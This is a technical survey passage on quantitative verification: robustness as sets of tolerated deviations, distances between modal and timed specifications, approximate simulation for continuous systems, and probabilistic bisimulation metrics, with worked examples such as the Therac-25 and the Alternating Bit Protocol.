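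Chatterjee and colleagues also define the reverse problem, model repair. Given a model that violates its specification, repair finds the smallest restriction that makes the model satisfy it. For the robot that may move or check at every step, forbidding a third move in a row is enough. Repair is useful for partly faulty systems, to which the model measure always assigns 1/2. In *Model measuring for discrete and hybrid systems*, Henzinger and Otop (2017) treat repair together with measuring and use the method to find suitable parameter values for hybrid systems.

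### Returning the tolerated changes themselves

A radius measures how much change a system tolerates but doesn't identify which changes it tolerates. In *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020) define robustness as the set of all traces that the environment wasn't expected to produce but under which the system still satisfies its specification. This set is often infinite, so their tool groups the traces into classes and prints a shortest example of each.

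They compare two protocols for sending messages over a channel. The naive protocol assumes that the channel is perfect. The Alternating Bit Protocol attaches a 0 or 1 to each message and resends it until the matching acknowledgement arrives. The tool finds 4 classes of tolerated traces for the naive protocol and 107 for the Alternating Bit Protocol. It explains 99 of the 107 by faults in the channel:

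| Fault | In a message | In an acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|
| lost | 23 | 22 |
| duplicated | 18 | 14 |
| bit corrupted | 8 | 8 |
| duplicated and corrupted | 4 | 2 |

In the other eight classes, the sender receives acknowledgements that the receiver never sent. Zhang and colleagues hadn't known that the protocol could tolerate these. They were also surprised that the naive protocol tolerated anything at all. All four of its classes involve corrupted bits, which it tolerates because the specification only requires inputs and outputs to alternate and doesn't constrain the bits. They wouldn't have found this gap in the specification from a number alone. The counts aren't a reliable score, however, because the number of classes depends on how the model's states divide up the traces.

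*On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations* (Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues, 2021) describes changes as extra transitions in the model of the environment. In its example, a drone gathers information around a building and must avoid a guard drone, which it expects to fly clockwise. One controller keeps the drone at a safe location, and another lets it visit every location. Of the 2,000 conceivable transitions, the cautious controller tolerates 1,936 and the other 1,928. The larger set contains the smaller one, so the cautious controller is strictly more tolerant. The sets also show which changes only the cautious controller tolerates, such as the guard unexpectedly jumping to location 2, since the bolder controller may fly the drone there at the same moment.

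The percentages mean little, because many of the 2,000 transitions are jumps that no real drone could make. A controller that blocks every action is the most tolerant, since it tolerates all 2,000. The robot I1's good robustness distance came from the same effect, so an engineer again has to check separately what a controller still does.

If a system is safe under each of two extra traces, it is also safe in an environment that can produce both, so there is one largest set of tolerated traces. But two extra transitions can together create a trace that neither creates alone, so they can be unsafe together even if each is safe on its own. Suppose a system may take at most two risky steps, and in the model it takes one, from state 1 to state 2, and then stops. Adding a risky step from 2 to 3 is safe. Adding only a risky step from 3 to 4 is also safe, because the system never reaches state 3.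 If both are added, the system can take three risky steps, which exceeds the limit.

There can therefore be several maximal sets of tolerated transitions, none of which contains another. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute all of them. Its main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed several patients with overdoses. Both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, pass an ordinary check if the operator types the expected keys. But the Therac-20 tolerates strictly more deviations, because hardware interlocks block an X-ray beam until a part called the flattener is in place. On the Therac-25, an operator who selects the electron beam, presses the "up" key and changes to X-ray can fire the beam too early. When the team changed the model of the terminal to ignore all keys until the flattener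 is in place, their tool computed equal robustness for the two machines.

The time needed to compute these sets depends on the property. If the specification only forbids certain states, and the controller never chooses an action that could lead to one in the original model, there is a single maximal set, which the 2021 method finds in time quadratic in the number of states. It took 31 seconds for 640 states and ran out of memory at 5,120. For general safety properties, the 2023 algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Its plain version did not finish on any of the seven case-study models within five minutes, while a version that skips redundant combinations took less than five seconds for each. Trained controllers are usually too large for these exhaustive methods, so researchers search for individual harmful changes instead.

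### What a radius leaves out

Once every set of changes has a price, the radius follows from the tolerated sets:

r = inf {price of D : D is a set of changes that the system doesn't tolerate}.

The radius depends only on the harmful set of changes with the smallest total distance. In the example with the risky steps, suppose each extra transition adds 1 to the distance and the two steps described are the only possible changes. The radius is then 2. If the environment could also add a risky step from state 2 back to itself, that change alone would allow any number of risky steps, and the radius would fall to 1. The system would still tolerate either of the other two changes on its own, but the radius would no longer reflect this.

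In the original design of the radiation machine that Zhang and colleagues studied, a single unexpected press of the "up" key can lead to an overdose, so the radius is 1 if we count operator errors. This is enough to reject the design, but it doesn't show which key is the problem. Comparing the sets does show this, and it yields three classes of operator behaviour that the redesign tolerates and the original doesn't, and none that only the original tolerates.

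Equal tolerated sets are also more informative than equal radii, which can be a coincidence. Meira-Góes and colleagues examined a voting machine under two requirements. The stronger one forbids a corrupt official to select, vote for or confirm a candidate, and the weaker one only forbids confirming. The tolerated sets were identical because an official who gets far enough to confirm a vote can also select and vote. The designers could therefore add a safeguard by asking for the password again at confirmation.

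An engineer can't always use sets to choose between designs. One design is more tolerant than another only if its sets cover all those of the other, and often each design tolerates something that the other doesn't. Designs can always be ranked by radius, but the ranking depends on the weight given to each deviation. If a lost packet and a forged packet both have weight 1, a design that fails after two losses ranks above one that fails after a single forgery, even if losses happen every minute and nobody ever forges a packet. Zhang and colleagues consider the two kinds of result complementary. An engineer who has the tolerated sets can compute the radius for any weights and see whether the ranking changes, but she can't recover the sets from a radius.

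## Comparing specifications that leave choices open, and systems built from parts

S1 allows the robot to move but never requires it to, so I1, which only checks the robot's battery, satisfies S1. A modal specification can exclude I1 because it marks every transition as either required or merely allowed. Engineers use modal specifications to compare designs before building them and to develop the parts of a large system separately. They therefore need a distance between two specifications, and rules for bounding the whole system's distance from the distances of its parts.

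### Required and allowed moves

Suppose we require every a-transition of S1 and the first b, from state 0 to state 1, but allow the second b, from 1 to 2, without requiring it. I1 now fails because it can't move at all. I2 and S1 both pass, since I2 omits only the optional second b and S1 includes it. Everything required is also allowed. An implementation leaves no choice open, because everything it allows is also required.

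One modal specification S refines another, T, if there is a relation between their states that contains the pair of initial states and has two properties for every related pair (s, t):

1. If S allows a move from s, then T allows a move with the same label from t, and the two moves lead to related states.
2. If T requires a move from t, then S requires a move with the same label from s, and the two moves lead to related states.

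A refinement can therefore withdraw permissions and add obligations, but not the reverse. An implementation satisfies T if it refines T.

An engineer ultimately wants to know whether every implementation of S also satisfies T, which is called thorough refinement. The relation above, called modal refinement, implies thorough refinement, but thorough refinement can also hold without it. For example, an email system receives a message, may check it for viruses, and must then deliver it. In S, the check is optional after every receipt. T has two optional transitions labelled "receive", one leading to a state where the check is required and the other to a state where it is forbidden. Any finished system that satisfies S either can check a message after receiving it or can't, so it also satisfies T. But modal refinement has to relate the state in S where the check is optional to one of these two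 states in T, and neither leaves the check optional. As with simulation and language inclusion, the stricter relation takes less computation. *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* notes that modal refinement takes polynomial time to check, whereas thorough refinement is complete for exponential time. The two are equivalent if T is deterministic.

Some requirements can't be expressed by marking each move as either required or allowed. Fahrenberg, Křetínský and colleagues (2014), in *Compositionality for Quantitative Specifications*, consider a process that must answer each request with a grant within 5 time units, or else do 2 to 4 units of further work, which resets the deadline. Requiring both moves would prevent the process from postponing the grant, while merely allowing both would let it do neither. Their specifications therefore have a third kind of mark, which requires at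 least one move out of a set.

### From refinement to a distance

In quantitative specifications, a label consists of an action and an interval of permitted numbers, such as "answer, 2 to 4 seconds". An implementation has a single number in place of each interval. A refinement's interval must lie within the original, so 2 to 4 seconds doesn't refine 3 to 6 seconds: the device might answer after 2. The yes-or-no check gives the same result whether a device might answer a second too early or a minute too early.

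The graded version has three layers. The first is a distance d(I, J) between two implementations. It is a bisimulation distance that adds up the differences between the numbers with a discount factor λ. If an action has no counterpart at all, the distance is infinite. (Most other trace distances work too.)

The second layer compares whole sets of implementations. The thorough distance from S to T is

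d_th(S, T) = sup over implementations I of S of inf over implementations J of T of d(I, J).

It measures how far an implementation of S can be, at worst, from the nearest implementation of T. This is the number an engineer wants, but a program can't find it by checking every implementation, because S and T usually have infinitely many.

The third layer, the modal distance, needs only the two specifications. For states s and t it is the smallest solution of

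d_m(s, t) = max(A, R), where

A = sup over moves allowed in s of inf over moves allowed in t of [d(k, ℓ) + λ · d_m(s′, t′)],

R = sup over moves required in t of inf over moves required in s of [d(k, ℓ) + λ · d_m(s′, t′)].

Here k is the label of the move in S and ℓ the label in T, and the moves lead to s′ and t′. A and R are graded versions of the two properties of modal refinement. If both labels have the same action, the distance from the interval [x₁, y₁] to [x₂, y₂] is

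max(x₂ − x₁, y₁ − y₂, 0),

which is how far the first interval sticks out of the second at either end.

Suppose specification S requires a device to answer requests forever, each after 2 to 4 seconds, and T requires 3 to 6 seconds. The label distance from S to T is max(3 − 2, 4 − 6, 0) = 1. With λ = 0.9 and one state in each specification, the modal distance satisfies d = 1 + 0.9d, so it is 10. The thorough distance is also 10, because the implementation of S farthest from T always answers after 2 seconds, the nearest implementation of T always answers after 3, and the discounted sum of one second per answer is 1/(1 − 0.9). In the other direction, the label distance is max(2 − 3, 6 − 4, 0) = 2 and the distance is 20, because T allows answers up to 2 seconds later than S does.

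The modal distance is never smaller than the thorough distance, so a small modal distance guarantees that every implementation of S is close to some implementation of T. If T is deterministic, as it is here, the two distances are equal. Otherwise, a large modal distance does not imply a large thorough distance. For example, the two email specifications above have a thorough distance of 0 but an infinite modal distance.

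Infinite distances also distinguish structural faults from timing faults. Suppose a specification requires the email system to receive a message in 1 to 3 time units and deliver it in 1 to 4. A system that takes 5 units to receive but delivers on time is 2 units late at every second step, so its distance is 2/(1 − 0.81), or about 10.5. A system that can check the same message repeatedly, when the specification allows only one check, is infinitely far away however fast it works. The correctness distance would give that system a finite score, because it gives wrong actions a finite penalty.

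### Adding up errors along a chain of designs

Large systems usually go through several descriptions, each more detailed than the one before. Like the correctness distance, the modal and thorough distances satisfy the triangle inequality. Each team therefore needs to compare its work only with the description it started from, and the sum of these distances is an upper bound on the distance between the first description and the last.

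Suppose the requirement is 3 to 6 seconds per answer and the design specifies 2 to 4, which is 1 second off. Two suppliers offer components that are each 1 second off from the design:

| Component | Distance from the design | Bound on the distance from the requirement | Actual distance from the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| answers in 1 to 4 seconds | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| answers in 2 to 5 seconds | 1 | 2 | 1 |

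The first component answers too early for the design, which was already too early for the requirement, so the errors add up. The second answers later than the design allows, but the requirement accepts answers up to 6 seconds. The bound doesn't distinguish between these cases. If the bound is too high, it is worth comparing the product directly with the requirement before rejecting the product.

The proof again combines two matching strategies, one between the component and the design, and one between the design and the requirement. For required moves, the matching runs in the opposite direction, from the requirement to the design and then to the component.

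For the correctness distance, Černý and colleagues also cover liveness conditions, under which Player 2 may have no optimal strategy with finite memory. They combine two finite-memory strategies that are each within ε/2 of optimal. This proves the inequality up to an error of ε, which can be as small as we like.

### Systems built from parts

In a synchronous composition, both parts take every step together and must agree on its label. For this case, Černý and colleagues state that the distance of the whole is at most the sum of the distances of the parts:

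d(S₁ × S₂, T₁ × T₂) ≤ d(S₁, T₁) + d(S₂, T₂).

Two components with a correctness distance of 1/10 each therefore make a system with a distance of at most 1/5. The system reaches 1/5 if one component errs in rounds 10, 20, 30 and so on, and the other in rounds 5, 15, 25 and so on. If both always err in the same round and we count each such round as one error, the distance is only 1/10.

In an asynchronous composition, only one part moves at each step. If the first part takes a share α of the steps in the long run, then under the limit average

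d(S₁ ‖ S₂, T₁ ‖ T₂) ≤ α · d(S₁, T₁) + (1 − α) · d(S₂, T₂).

If two components are each at distance 1/10 from their specifications, the combined system is now at distance at most 1/10, whatever share of the steps each component takes. If the distances are 1/10 and 3/10 and the closer component takes three quarters of the steps, the bound is 3/40 + 3/40 = 3/20. An engineer who doesn't know the shares can use the larger of the two distances as the bound.

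These bounds can save a lot of computation. If two implementations and their specifications have 30 states each, the composed systems have up to 900 states. Under the same assumptions as before, the running-time bound for the correctness distance is 44 minutes for each part and about 55 million years for the composed system.

The synchronous rule works if each part of the specification can mislabel its own transitions before the parts are composed. Taken literally, however, the 2010 definitions compose the specifications first and add the wrong labels afterwards, and then the rule can fail. Suppose we add a shutdown to S1, a transition labelled c from state 2 to a state where only c is possible. I3, which moves forever, still has distance 1/3. The second part is a radio that can take part in moves and shutdowns but not in battery checks. It meets its own specification exactly, so the distances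 of the parts add up to 1/3. The composed specification has no battery checks, because the radio can't take part in them. After two moves only the shutdown remains, so every later move is an error and the distance is 1. If S1 may mislabel its own battery check as a move before we compose it with the radio, the distance is again 1/3.

The modal distance obeys the same addition rule. How close a system's distance comes to the bound depends on how the numbers combine. If two jobs run one after the other on a single processor, their times add up, so two jobs that are each 1 second too slow can make the system 2 seconds too slow. If they run in parallel and the system waits for the slower one, the system is at most 1 second too slow.

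### Choosing a component when none fits exactly

The interface simulation distance counts both refused inputs and forbidden outputs, so an engineer can use it to rank off-the-shelf components. In the earlier example, the vendor's component refused the input b, which the designer needed, and could answer with c or e. Černý and colleagues add a second requirement, which describes exactly the vendor's component. With a penalty of 1 per wrong label, the distances are:

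| Component | First requirement | Second requirement |
|---|---|---|
| original | 1 | 0 |
| also accepts b | 1/2 | 0 |
| answers only with c | 1/2 | 0 |

Either changed version is better than the original because it is closer to the first requirement and still satisfies the second. The tie between the two changed versions depends on the penalties. If the penalty is 3 for a refused input and 1 for a wrong output, the version that accepts b stays at 1/2, while the version that answers only with c rises to 3/2.

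The other example is a protocol for an unreliable medium. The specification lets the sender retransmit a message as often as it likes or abort. One implementation reports a failure after one unsuccessful attempt, and another after two. Player 2 can match a reported failure with an abort at a penalty of 1. The first implementation's worst-case cycle is "send, transmit, no acknowledgement, fail", which has four steps, so its distance is 1/4. A second attempt lengthens the cycle to six steps, so the second implementation's distance is 1/6. Both senders fail on every message in the worst case, and the second has a smaller distance only because its cycle is longer.

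The comparison is more informative once the medium is part of the system. With a medium that never fails twice in a row, the distance falls to 1/8 for the first sender and to 0 for the second, which is then as good as the specification. With a perfect medium, both distances would be 0. Černý and colleagues prove that composing the requirement and the component with the same third interface never increases the distance between them. In the composed game, Player 2 keeps her strategy for the component and copies every move of the third interface without penalty. The theorem restricts the error model so that, for instance, she can't use a wrong label to produce an output that belongs to the third interface.

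### Which laws survive

Yes-or-no specification theories come with laws that allow engineers to work on parts and requirements separately. Some of these laws have a graded version and others don't:

| Operation | Yes-or-no law | Graded version |
|---|---|---|
| composition | if each part refines its specification, so does the whole | distances add up |
| quotient | a new part refines the quotient exactly when the whole refines the overall specification | both distances are equal if the first is finite |
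| determinization | every specification has a smallest deterministic one that includes it | the result can be further from a third specification |
| conjunction | whatever refines both specifications refines their conjunction | fails |

The quotient is the most general specification for a missing part, given an existing part whose specification must be deterministic. Suppose a job should take 5 to 9 seconds and the existing part takes 2 to 3. Subtracting the lower limits and the upper limits leaves 3 to 6 seconds for the missing part. If a supplier offers a part that takes 4 to 7 seconds, that part is 1 second off. The whole job then takes 6 to 10 seconds, which is also 1 second off, consistent with the law.

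Now suppose the job is optional but must take exactly 9 seconds if done. The subtraction gives a lower limit of 7 and an upper limit of 6, because no new part can cancel the variation in the existing one. The quotient therefore forbids the job, and any part that can do it is infinitely far from the quotient. Yet a part that takes exactly 7 seconds brings the total to 9 or 10, at most 1 second off. *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* recommends relaxing the overall specification in such cases. If that specification permits 9 to 10 seconds, the quotient permits exactly 7.

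Determinization merges states that a system can reach with the same action, which would be useful because the modal distance is exact for a deterministic target. But merging can combine errors that never occur together. Suppose a device answers two requests and may be 3 seconds late with either answer, but not both. With λ = 0.9, its distance from a specification that requires punctual answers is max(3, 3 · 0.9) = 3. The merged version does not distinguish which answer was late, so it allows both to be late, and its distance is 3 + 3 · 0.9 = 5.7.

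Conjunction fails more severely. Suppose one specification says that if the device answers, it must do so after 2 to 4 seconds, and another says 6 to 8. A device that answers after 5 seconds is only 1 second off each. But no answer can satisfy both, so their conjunction allows only devices that never answer, and this device is infinitely far from the conjunction. The thesis proves that no other definition of conjunction avoids this while keeping the yes-or-no laws. *Weighted Modal Transition Systems* (2012) describes the problems with conjunction and determinization as a fundamental limitation of any reasonable quantitative theory of this kind.

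The conjunction of 2 to 4 seconds and 3 to 6 seconds is 3 to 4 seconds. A device that answers after 5 seconds is 1 second off from it, which is the larger of its distances from the two separate specifications. When the intervals don't overlap, as with 2 to 4 and 6 to 8 seconds, no device can satisfy both. *A Robust Specification Theory for Modal Event-Clock Automata* (Fahrenberg and Legay, 2012) therefore widens the intervals before taking the conjunction. Widening these two by 1 second gives 1 to 5 and 5 to 9, and a device that answers after 5 seconds satisfies both. The amount of widening limits how far an implementation can be from the original specification. With λ = 0.9, every implementation of a specification widened by 1 second is within 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 of an implementation of the original.

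An engineer looking for a compromise may not need the conjunction. She can compute the distance to each specification separately and choose the design that minimizes the larger of the two, as with the schedulers for two processes that compete for grants. The infinite distance is still useful as a warning that the two requirements contradict each other, which neither separate distance would give.

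## Distances for systems with clocks, continuous states and chance

An implementation can agree exactly with S1 on a label, since a robot either checks its battery or doesn't, but two systems almost never agree exactly on a real number. If a specification requires a signal after 10 seconds and a device sends it after 10.001, Player 2 loses the exact simulation game in the first round. For times, temperatures and probabilities, we therefore have to relax the matching rule so that Player 2 only has to stay close to Player 1, and the distance measures how close she can stay.

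### Clocks

A timed automaton is a finite automaton with clocks that all run at the same speed. A transition can require, for example, that a clock shows at most 10 seconds, and it can reset clocks to zero. No algorithm can decide in general whether every timed trace of one timed automaton is also a timed trace of another. Timed simulation is decidable, so the game is even more useful here than for plain transition systems.

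Chatterjee and Prabhu (2012), in *Quantitative Timed Simulation Functions and Refinement Metrics for Timed Systems*, let Player 2 choose her own times. She must still produce the same events in the same order, otherwise the distance is infinite. Let mᵢ be the difference between the times of the i-th event in the two runs, measured from the start of the run. There are three distances:

- The maximal mismatch is the supremum of all mᵢ.
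- The eventual mismatch is the limit, as n grows, of the supremum of mᵢ over all i ≥ n. It ignores everything that happens only at the beginning.
- The average mismatch is the long-run average of the mᵢ, with a lim sup where the averages don't converge.

Suppose two machines repeat the events a, b and c every 15 seconds. These are the times of the events in the first two cycles:

| Event | a | b | c | a | b | c |
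|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 10 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| Second machine | 1 | 10 | 15 | 16 | 25 | 30 |
| Mismatch | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The maximal and eventual mismatches are both 9 seconds, and the average is 3. If the machines differed only in the timing of the first a, the maximal mismatch would still be 9, but the eventual and average mismatches would be 0. If one machine sent a signal every second and the other every two seconds, the n-th mismatch would be n seconds and all three distances would be infinite.

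The maximal mismatch is the maximum lead from the earlier list of trace distances. The average mismatch averages the accumulated lead, whereas the limit average in that list averages the error of each step. The earlier device that always waits 11 seconds instead of 10 has a limit average of 1 but an infinite average mismatch.

Timed models also allow runs that no physical system can produce. A run might take steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a second and so on, and never reach the end of the first second. Chatterjee and Prabhu give a play the value 0 if Player 1 stops time in this way. Without this rule, Player 1 could do so while the mismatch is 9 seconds, and a system that is wrong only at the start would get an eventual mismatch of 9 seconds instead of 0.

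Clocks have infinitely many possible values, so the program first has to make the game finite:

1. It replaces the time of each event by the number of whole seconds that have passed. Events at 0.9 and 1.1 seconds are then 1 apart instead of 0.2. This rounding changes a finite distance by at most 1.
2. It merges clock values into regions. Two sets of clock values belong to the same region if the whole-number parts agree, the fractional parts are in the same order, and the same clocks show an exact whole number.
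3. It solves the game on the regions. The weight of each round is the difference between the whole seconds that the two systems spent on it.

An engineer who needs more accuracy can measure time in tenths of a second, which reduces the error to 0.1 seconds but creates more regions. For an automaton with 10 locations and two clocks that run up to 10 seconds, the standard bound on the number of regions is 38,720 when time is measured in seconds and about 3.3 million when it is measured in tenths of a second. The game then pairs these regions with those of the other system.

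The mismatch is a running total of the weights, so an ordinary mean-payoff solver can't compute its average. Chatterjee and Prabhu illustrate the problem with a player who borrows money. On one loop, her balance goes through 0, −9, −5 and −1, and on another through 0, −5, −3 and −1. Both loops return to 0, so the average weight is 0 on each, but her average debt is 15/4 on the first and 9/4 on the second. Chatterjee and Prabhu give new algorithms for such games that can be used to compute all three distances to any desired accuracy.

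### Continuous states

Suppose a room is 4 degrees too warm and a controller cools it toward the target temperature. Let x be the number of degrees above the target in the real room, and z the number in the engineer's model. With time in hours, the room follows x′ = −x and the model follows z′ = −2z, so the model cools faster. The two temperatures are equal at the start and differ at every later moment.

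Approximate simulation allows outputs to differ by up to a precision ε instead of requiring them to be equal. A relation between the states of two systems is an approximate simulation if, for every pair of states in it, the outputs differ by at most ε and, starting from those states, every trajectory of the first system can be matched by a trajectory of the second that keeps the pair in the relation forever. Approximate bisimulation requires this in both directions. When ε = 0, both definitions become the exact ones.

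It would be hopeless to compare all trajectories one by one. Girard and Pappas, in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*, instead use functions similar to the Lyapunov functions with which control engineers prove that a system settles down. For two systems without inputs, such a certificate is a function V(x, z) with two properties:

- V(x, z) is at least the square of the gap between the outputs.
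- V never increases while both systems run.

The squared gap at any time is then at most the current value of V, which is at most its starting value. So the square root of that starting value is a valid ε.

The squared gap (x − z)² is not a certificate for the room, because it starts at 0 and then grows. The certificate needs an additional term that is large enough at the start to cover this growth:

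V(x, z) = (x − z)² + z²/8

The first property clearly holds. For the second, we differentiate V along the motion of the two systems:

2(x − z)(−x + 2z) − z²/2 = −2(x − 1.5z)²

This is never positive, so V never increases. If both temperatures start 4 degrees above the target, V starts at 2 and ε is √2, or about 1.41 degrees. We can solve these equations exactly, and the largest gap is 1 degree, after 42 minutes. The certificate overestimates the gap, but it also works for systems whose equations we can't solve.

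If each system can start anywhere from 0 to 4 degrees above the target, Player 2 also chooses a starting state. When the real room starts at 4 degrees, her best choice for the model under this certificate is about 3.56, which gives ε = 4/3. When the model starts at 4 degrees, her best choice for the real room is also 4, which gives ε = √2. The model therefore simulates the room with precision 4/3, while the bisimulation has precision √2.

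### From the model to the real system

An engineer can use ε to verify the real system by checking only the model. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *MTL Robust Testing and Verification for LPV Systems*, do this for specifications in metric temporal logic, whose formulas can contain deadlines. They make the specification stricter, or "robustified", by shrinking each region the output should be in by ε on every side and expanding each region it should avoid by ε. If the model satisfies the stricter specification, the real system satisfies the original.

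Suppose the room must never be more than 6 degrees above the target and must come within 2 degrees of it within an hour. With ε = 1.41, the model must stay below 4.59 degrees above the target and come within 0.59 degrees of it within an hour. The model starts at 4 degrees above the target and reaches 0.54 after an hour, so it passes, and the real room therefore meets the original requirement. The room is 1.47 degrees above the target after an hour.

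If the model fails the stricter specification, the real room may still meet the original one. With a deadline of 54 minutes, for example, the model is still 0.66 degrees above the target and fails, although the real room has already reached 1.63 degrees and passes. A tighter certificate would remove this false alarm.

Fainekos and Pappas use the method for systems with uncertain parameters, such as an electrical transmission line with five sections whose capacitances can vary over time within known limits. The voltages must never exceed 2 units, and the voltage at the receiving end must soon settle near 1. There are infinitely many possible circuits, so they select one with fixed capacitances and look for a certificate that bounds its distance from all the others. The certificate's second property must then hold for every combination of parameter values. They only need to check the 32 extreme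 combinations of the five parameters because of how they let the parameters enter the equations.

For linear systems and quadratic functions V, both properties are linear conditions on the coefficients of V, so standard optimisation software can search for a solution. *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems* (Girard, Julius and Pappas, 2007) extends the certificates to systems that also make discrete jumps, and gives effective algorithms for several classes of them. Exact verification is undecidable for continuous and hybrid systems in general. Failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the systems are far apart, since one may exist among functions the program didn't search.

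Chatterjee and Prabhu point out that approximate simulation can't account for differences in timing, because it compares outputs at the same moment. If a heater switches from 0 to 1,000 watts a millisecond late, the distance is 1,000 watts. Their own distances have the opposite limitation, because any wrong event makes them infinite. They mention that an engineer can instead add a penalty for wrong events, and that other researchers have combined timing and output errors for hybrid systems. The resulting games are undecidable in general, but a program can solve them under additional conditions.

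### Chance

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a transition system in which a controller chooses one of the available moves in each state, and each move has a probability distribution over the next states. Each state also has observable values between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "task done". Exact probabilistic bisimulation requires the probabilities of matching moves to be equal, so a machine that succeeds with probability 0.9 is as different from one that succeeds with probability 0.8999 as from one that always fails.

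Behavioural metrics compare the distributions by optimal transport. We treat each distribution as a pile of sand spread over the states and ask how much work it takes to turn one pile into the other. Moving a unit of probability from state u to state v costs d(u, v). For distributions p and q, the cost is

D(p, q) = min Σ λ(u, v) · d(u, v),

where λ(u, v) is the amount moved from u to v. The amounts that leave each state u must add up to p(u), and those that arrive at each state v must add up to q(v). This is a linear program, for which fast algorithms exist.

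Suppose state s leads to success with probability 0.9 and state t with probability 0.8. Both otherwise lead to failure, and the process then stays where it is. Success and failure have distance 1 because their observable values are 1 and 0. The cheapest plan is:

| | t succeeds | t fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s succeeds | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| s fails | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

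Only the 0.1 in the top row moves between different outcomes, so the distance between s and t is 0.1. Pairing the outcomes independently would give 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.26, but the definition takes the minimum over all pairings.

The costs d(u, v) are themselves distances between states, so the definition is circular. A program starts with d = 0 and repeatedly applies

d(s, t) = max(observable difference, max over moves in s of the min over moves in t of D),

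where both players may also randomise between moves. The results increase towards the smallest solution, which is the directed simulation metric. For the symmetric bisimulation metric, Player 1 may choose in each round which of the two states he moves from.

### What the metric says about values

The symmetric metric limits how much the value of any property can differ between two states. *Game Refinement Relations and Metrics* (de Alfaro, Majumdar and colleagues, 2008) uses the quantitative μ-calculus, a logic whose formulas have values between 0 and 1. These formulas can express the highest probability with which a controller can reach a goal or avoid a danger. The distance between two states is the largest difference in value over all formulas. In the example, the probability of success differs by 0.1, and no formula differs by more. If success is worth 100 euros and failure nothing, the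 expected payoffs differ by at most 10 euros.

For rewards that accumulate over time, we can add up the differences with a discount factor γ. The distance then satisfies

d(s, t) = difference in reward + γ · D,

where Player 1 again chooses the state and the move that make the right-hand side large, and Player 2 chooses the best reply. The highest achievable values of s and t then differ by at most d(s, t). We can prove this one step at a time. If the bound holds for all next states, the transport plan shows that the expected future values differ by at most D. For example, if one machine earns 0.9 per step forever and another 0.8, and γ = 0.9, the distance is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Their values are 9 and 8, so the bound is exact. It applies only to the best achievable values. A particular policy may play well in s and badly in t, even if the two states have distance 0.

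Discounting also helps with systems that are certain to fail eventually, which all have distance 1 from a perfect system under the undiscounted metric. If a machine fails with probability 0.001 at each step and we discount each step by 0.99, its distance from a machine that never fails drops from 1 to about 0.09.

### Choice and an opponent

The directed metric matters when one state offers more choices than the other. Suppose s still has one move, with success probability 0.9, while t has a hasty move with probability 0.8 and a careful one with 0.95. The distance from s to t is 0, because Player 2 can match 0.9 exactly by playing the careful move with probability 2/3 and the hasty one with probability 1/3. The distance from t to s is 0.1, because Player 1 can play the hasty move and Player 2's only reply from s has success probability 0.9. A controller can therefore achieve from t whatever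 it can achieve from s, but not the reverse.

de Alfaro and colleagues extend the metric to games in which the controller faces an opponent and both move at the same time. The obvious definition would again require Player 2 to reproduce distributions over next states. For games this turns out to be too strict, since it separates some states from which the players can achieve exactly the same values. Their definition compares guarantees instead. Let k assign a value to each state, such that k(u) − k(v) is at most d(u, v), and let G(k, s) be the highest expected value of k that the controller can guarantee one step after s. The directed distance is

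d(s, t) = max(observable difference, max over k of [G(k, s) − G(k, t)]).

The two definitions agree for MDPs, but not for games. A coin game shows why guarantees and randomisation matter. In s, the controller and the opponent each pick one of two sides, and the controller wins if they pick the same one. In t, there are three sides to pick from. If neither player may randomise, the opponent can always avoid a match, so the controller can't guarantee any chance of winning in either state. With randomisation, the controller can guarantee winning with probability 1/2 in s and 1/3 in t. The formula gives the difference, 1/6, as the distance from s to t.

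The distance can be irrational even if every probability in the game is a fraction, so a program can't always write it down exactly. De Alfaro and colleagues show how to approximate it to any accuracy by expressing the definition as a formula about real numbers, a type of formula whose truth is decidable. *Algorithms for Game Metrics* (2008) gives faster methods:

| | MDPs and games where players take turns | Games with simultaneous moves |
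|---|---|---|
| one step of the iteration | polynomial time | no polynomial method given |
| approximating the distance | polynomial memory | exponential time |
| deciding whether the distance is 0 | polynomial time | exponential time |

A program with polynomial memory may still take exponential time. The iteration is often more practical. An engineer can stop it early, but the result is then a lower bound on the distance.

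The trace-inclusion distance also has a probabilistic counterpart. In *Logical Characterization of Trace Metrics*, Castiglioni and Tini (2017) fix all the choices of a process, which leaves only chance, and compare the resulting probabilities of traces by optimal transport. Then, for each way of fixing one process's choices, they look for the closest match in the other. Here too, the distance equals the largest difference in the values of logical formulas. *Approximation Metrics based on Probabilistic Bisimulations for General State-Space Markov Processes* (Abate, 2011) surveys metrics based on approximate versions of probabilistic bisimulation for systems with infinitely many states, such as a room with random draughts.

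### Certificates from neural networks

Finding the function V by hand is feasible for a room, but not for most nonlinear systems. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes how a neural network can represent a certificate. The method alternates between two programs:

1. The learner trains the network on sampled states. Its loss function penalises every violation of the required properties.
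2. The verifier, a solver for logical and arithmetic formulas, searches all states for a violation. If it finds one, the learner adds it to the samples and trains again. If none exists, the certificate is proven.

In the room example, a learner might first propose the squared gap (x − z)². The verifier could return x = 1.1 and z = 1, where this function increases. The final certificate is as reliable as one found by hand, because the proof doesn't depend on the training.

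This work deals with certificates such as Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates, which prove that a system never enters an unsafe region. They usually concern a single system, but two systems without inputs can be treated as one system with state (x, z), so the same loop could search for a simulation certificate. If Player 2 has choices, the verifier's task is harder, because it must show that Player 2 has a suitable reply to every move of Player 1, not just that no state violates a fixed formula.

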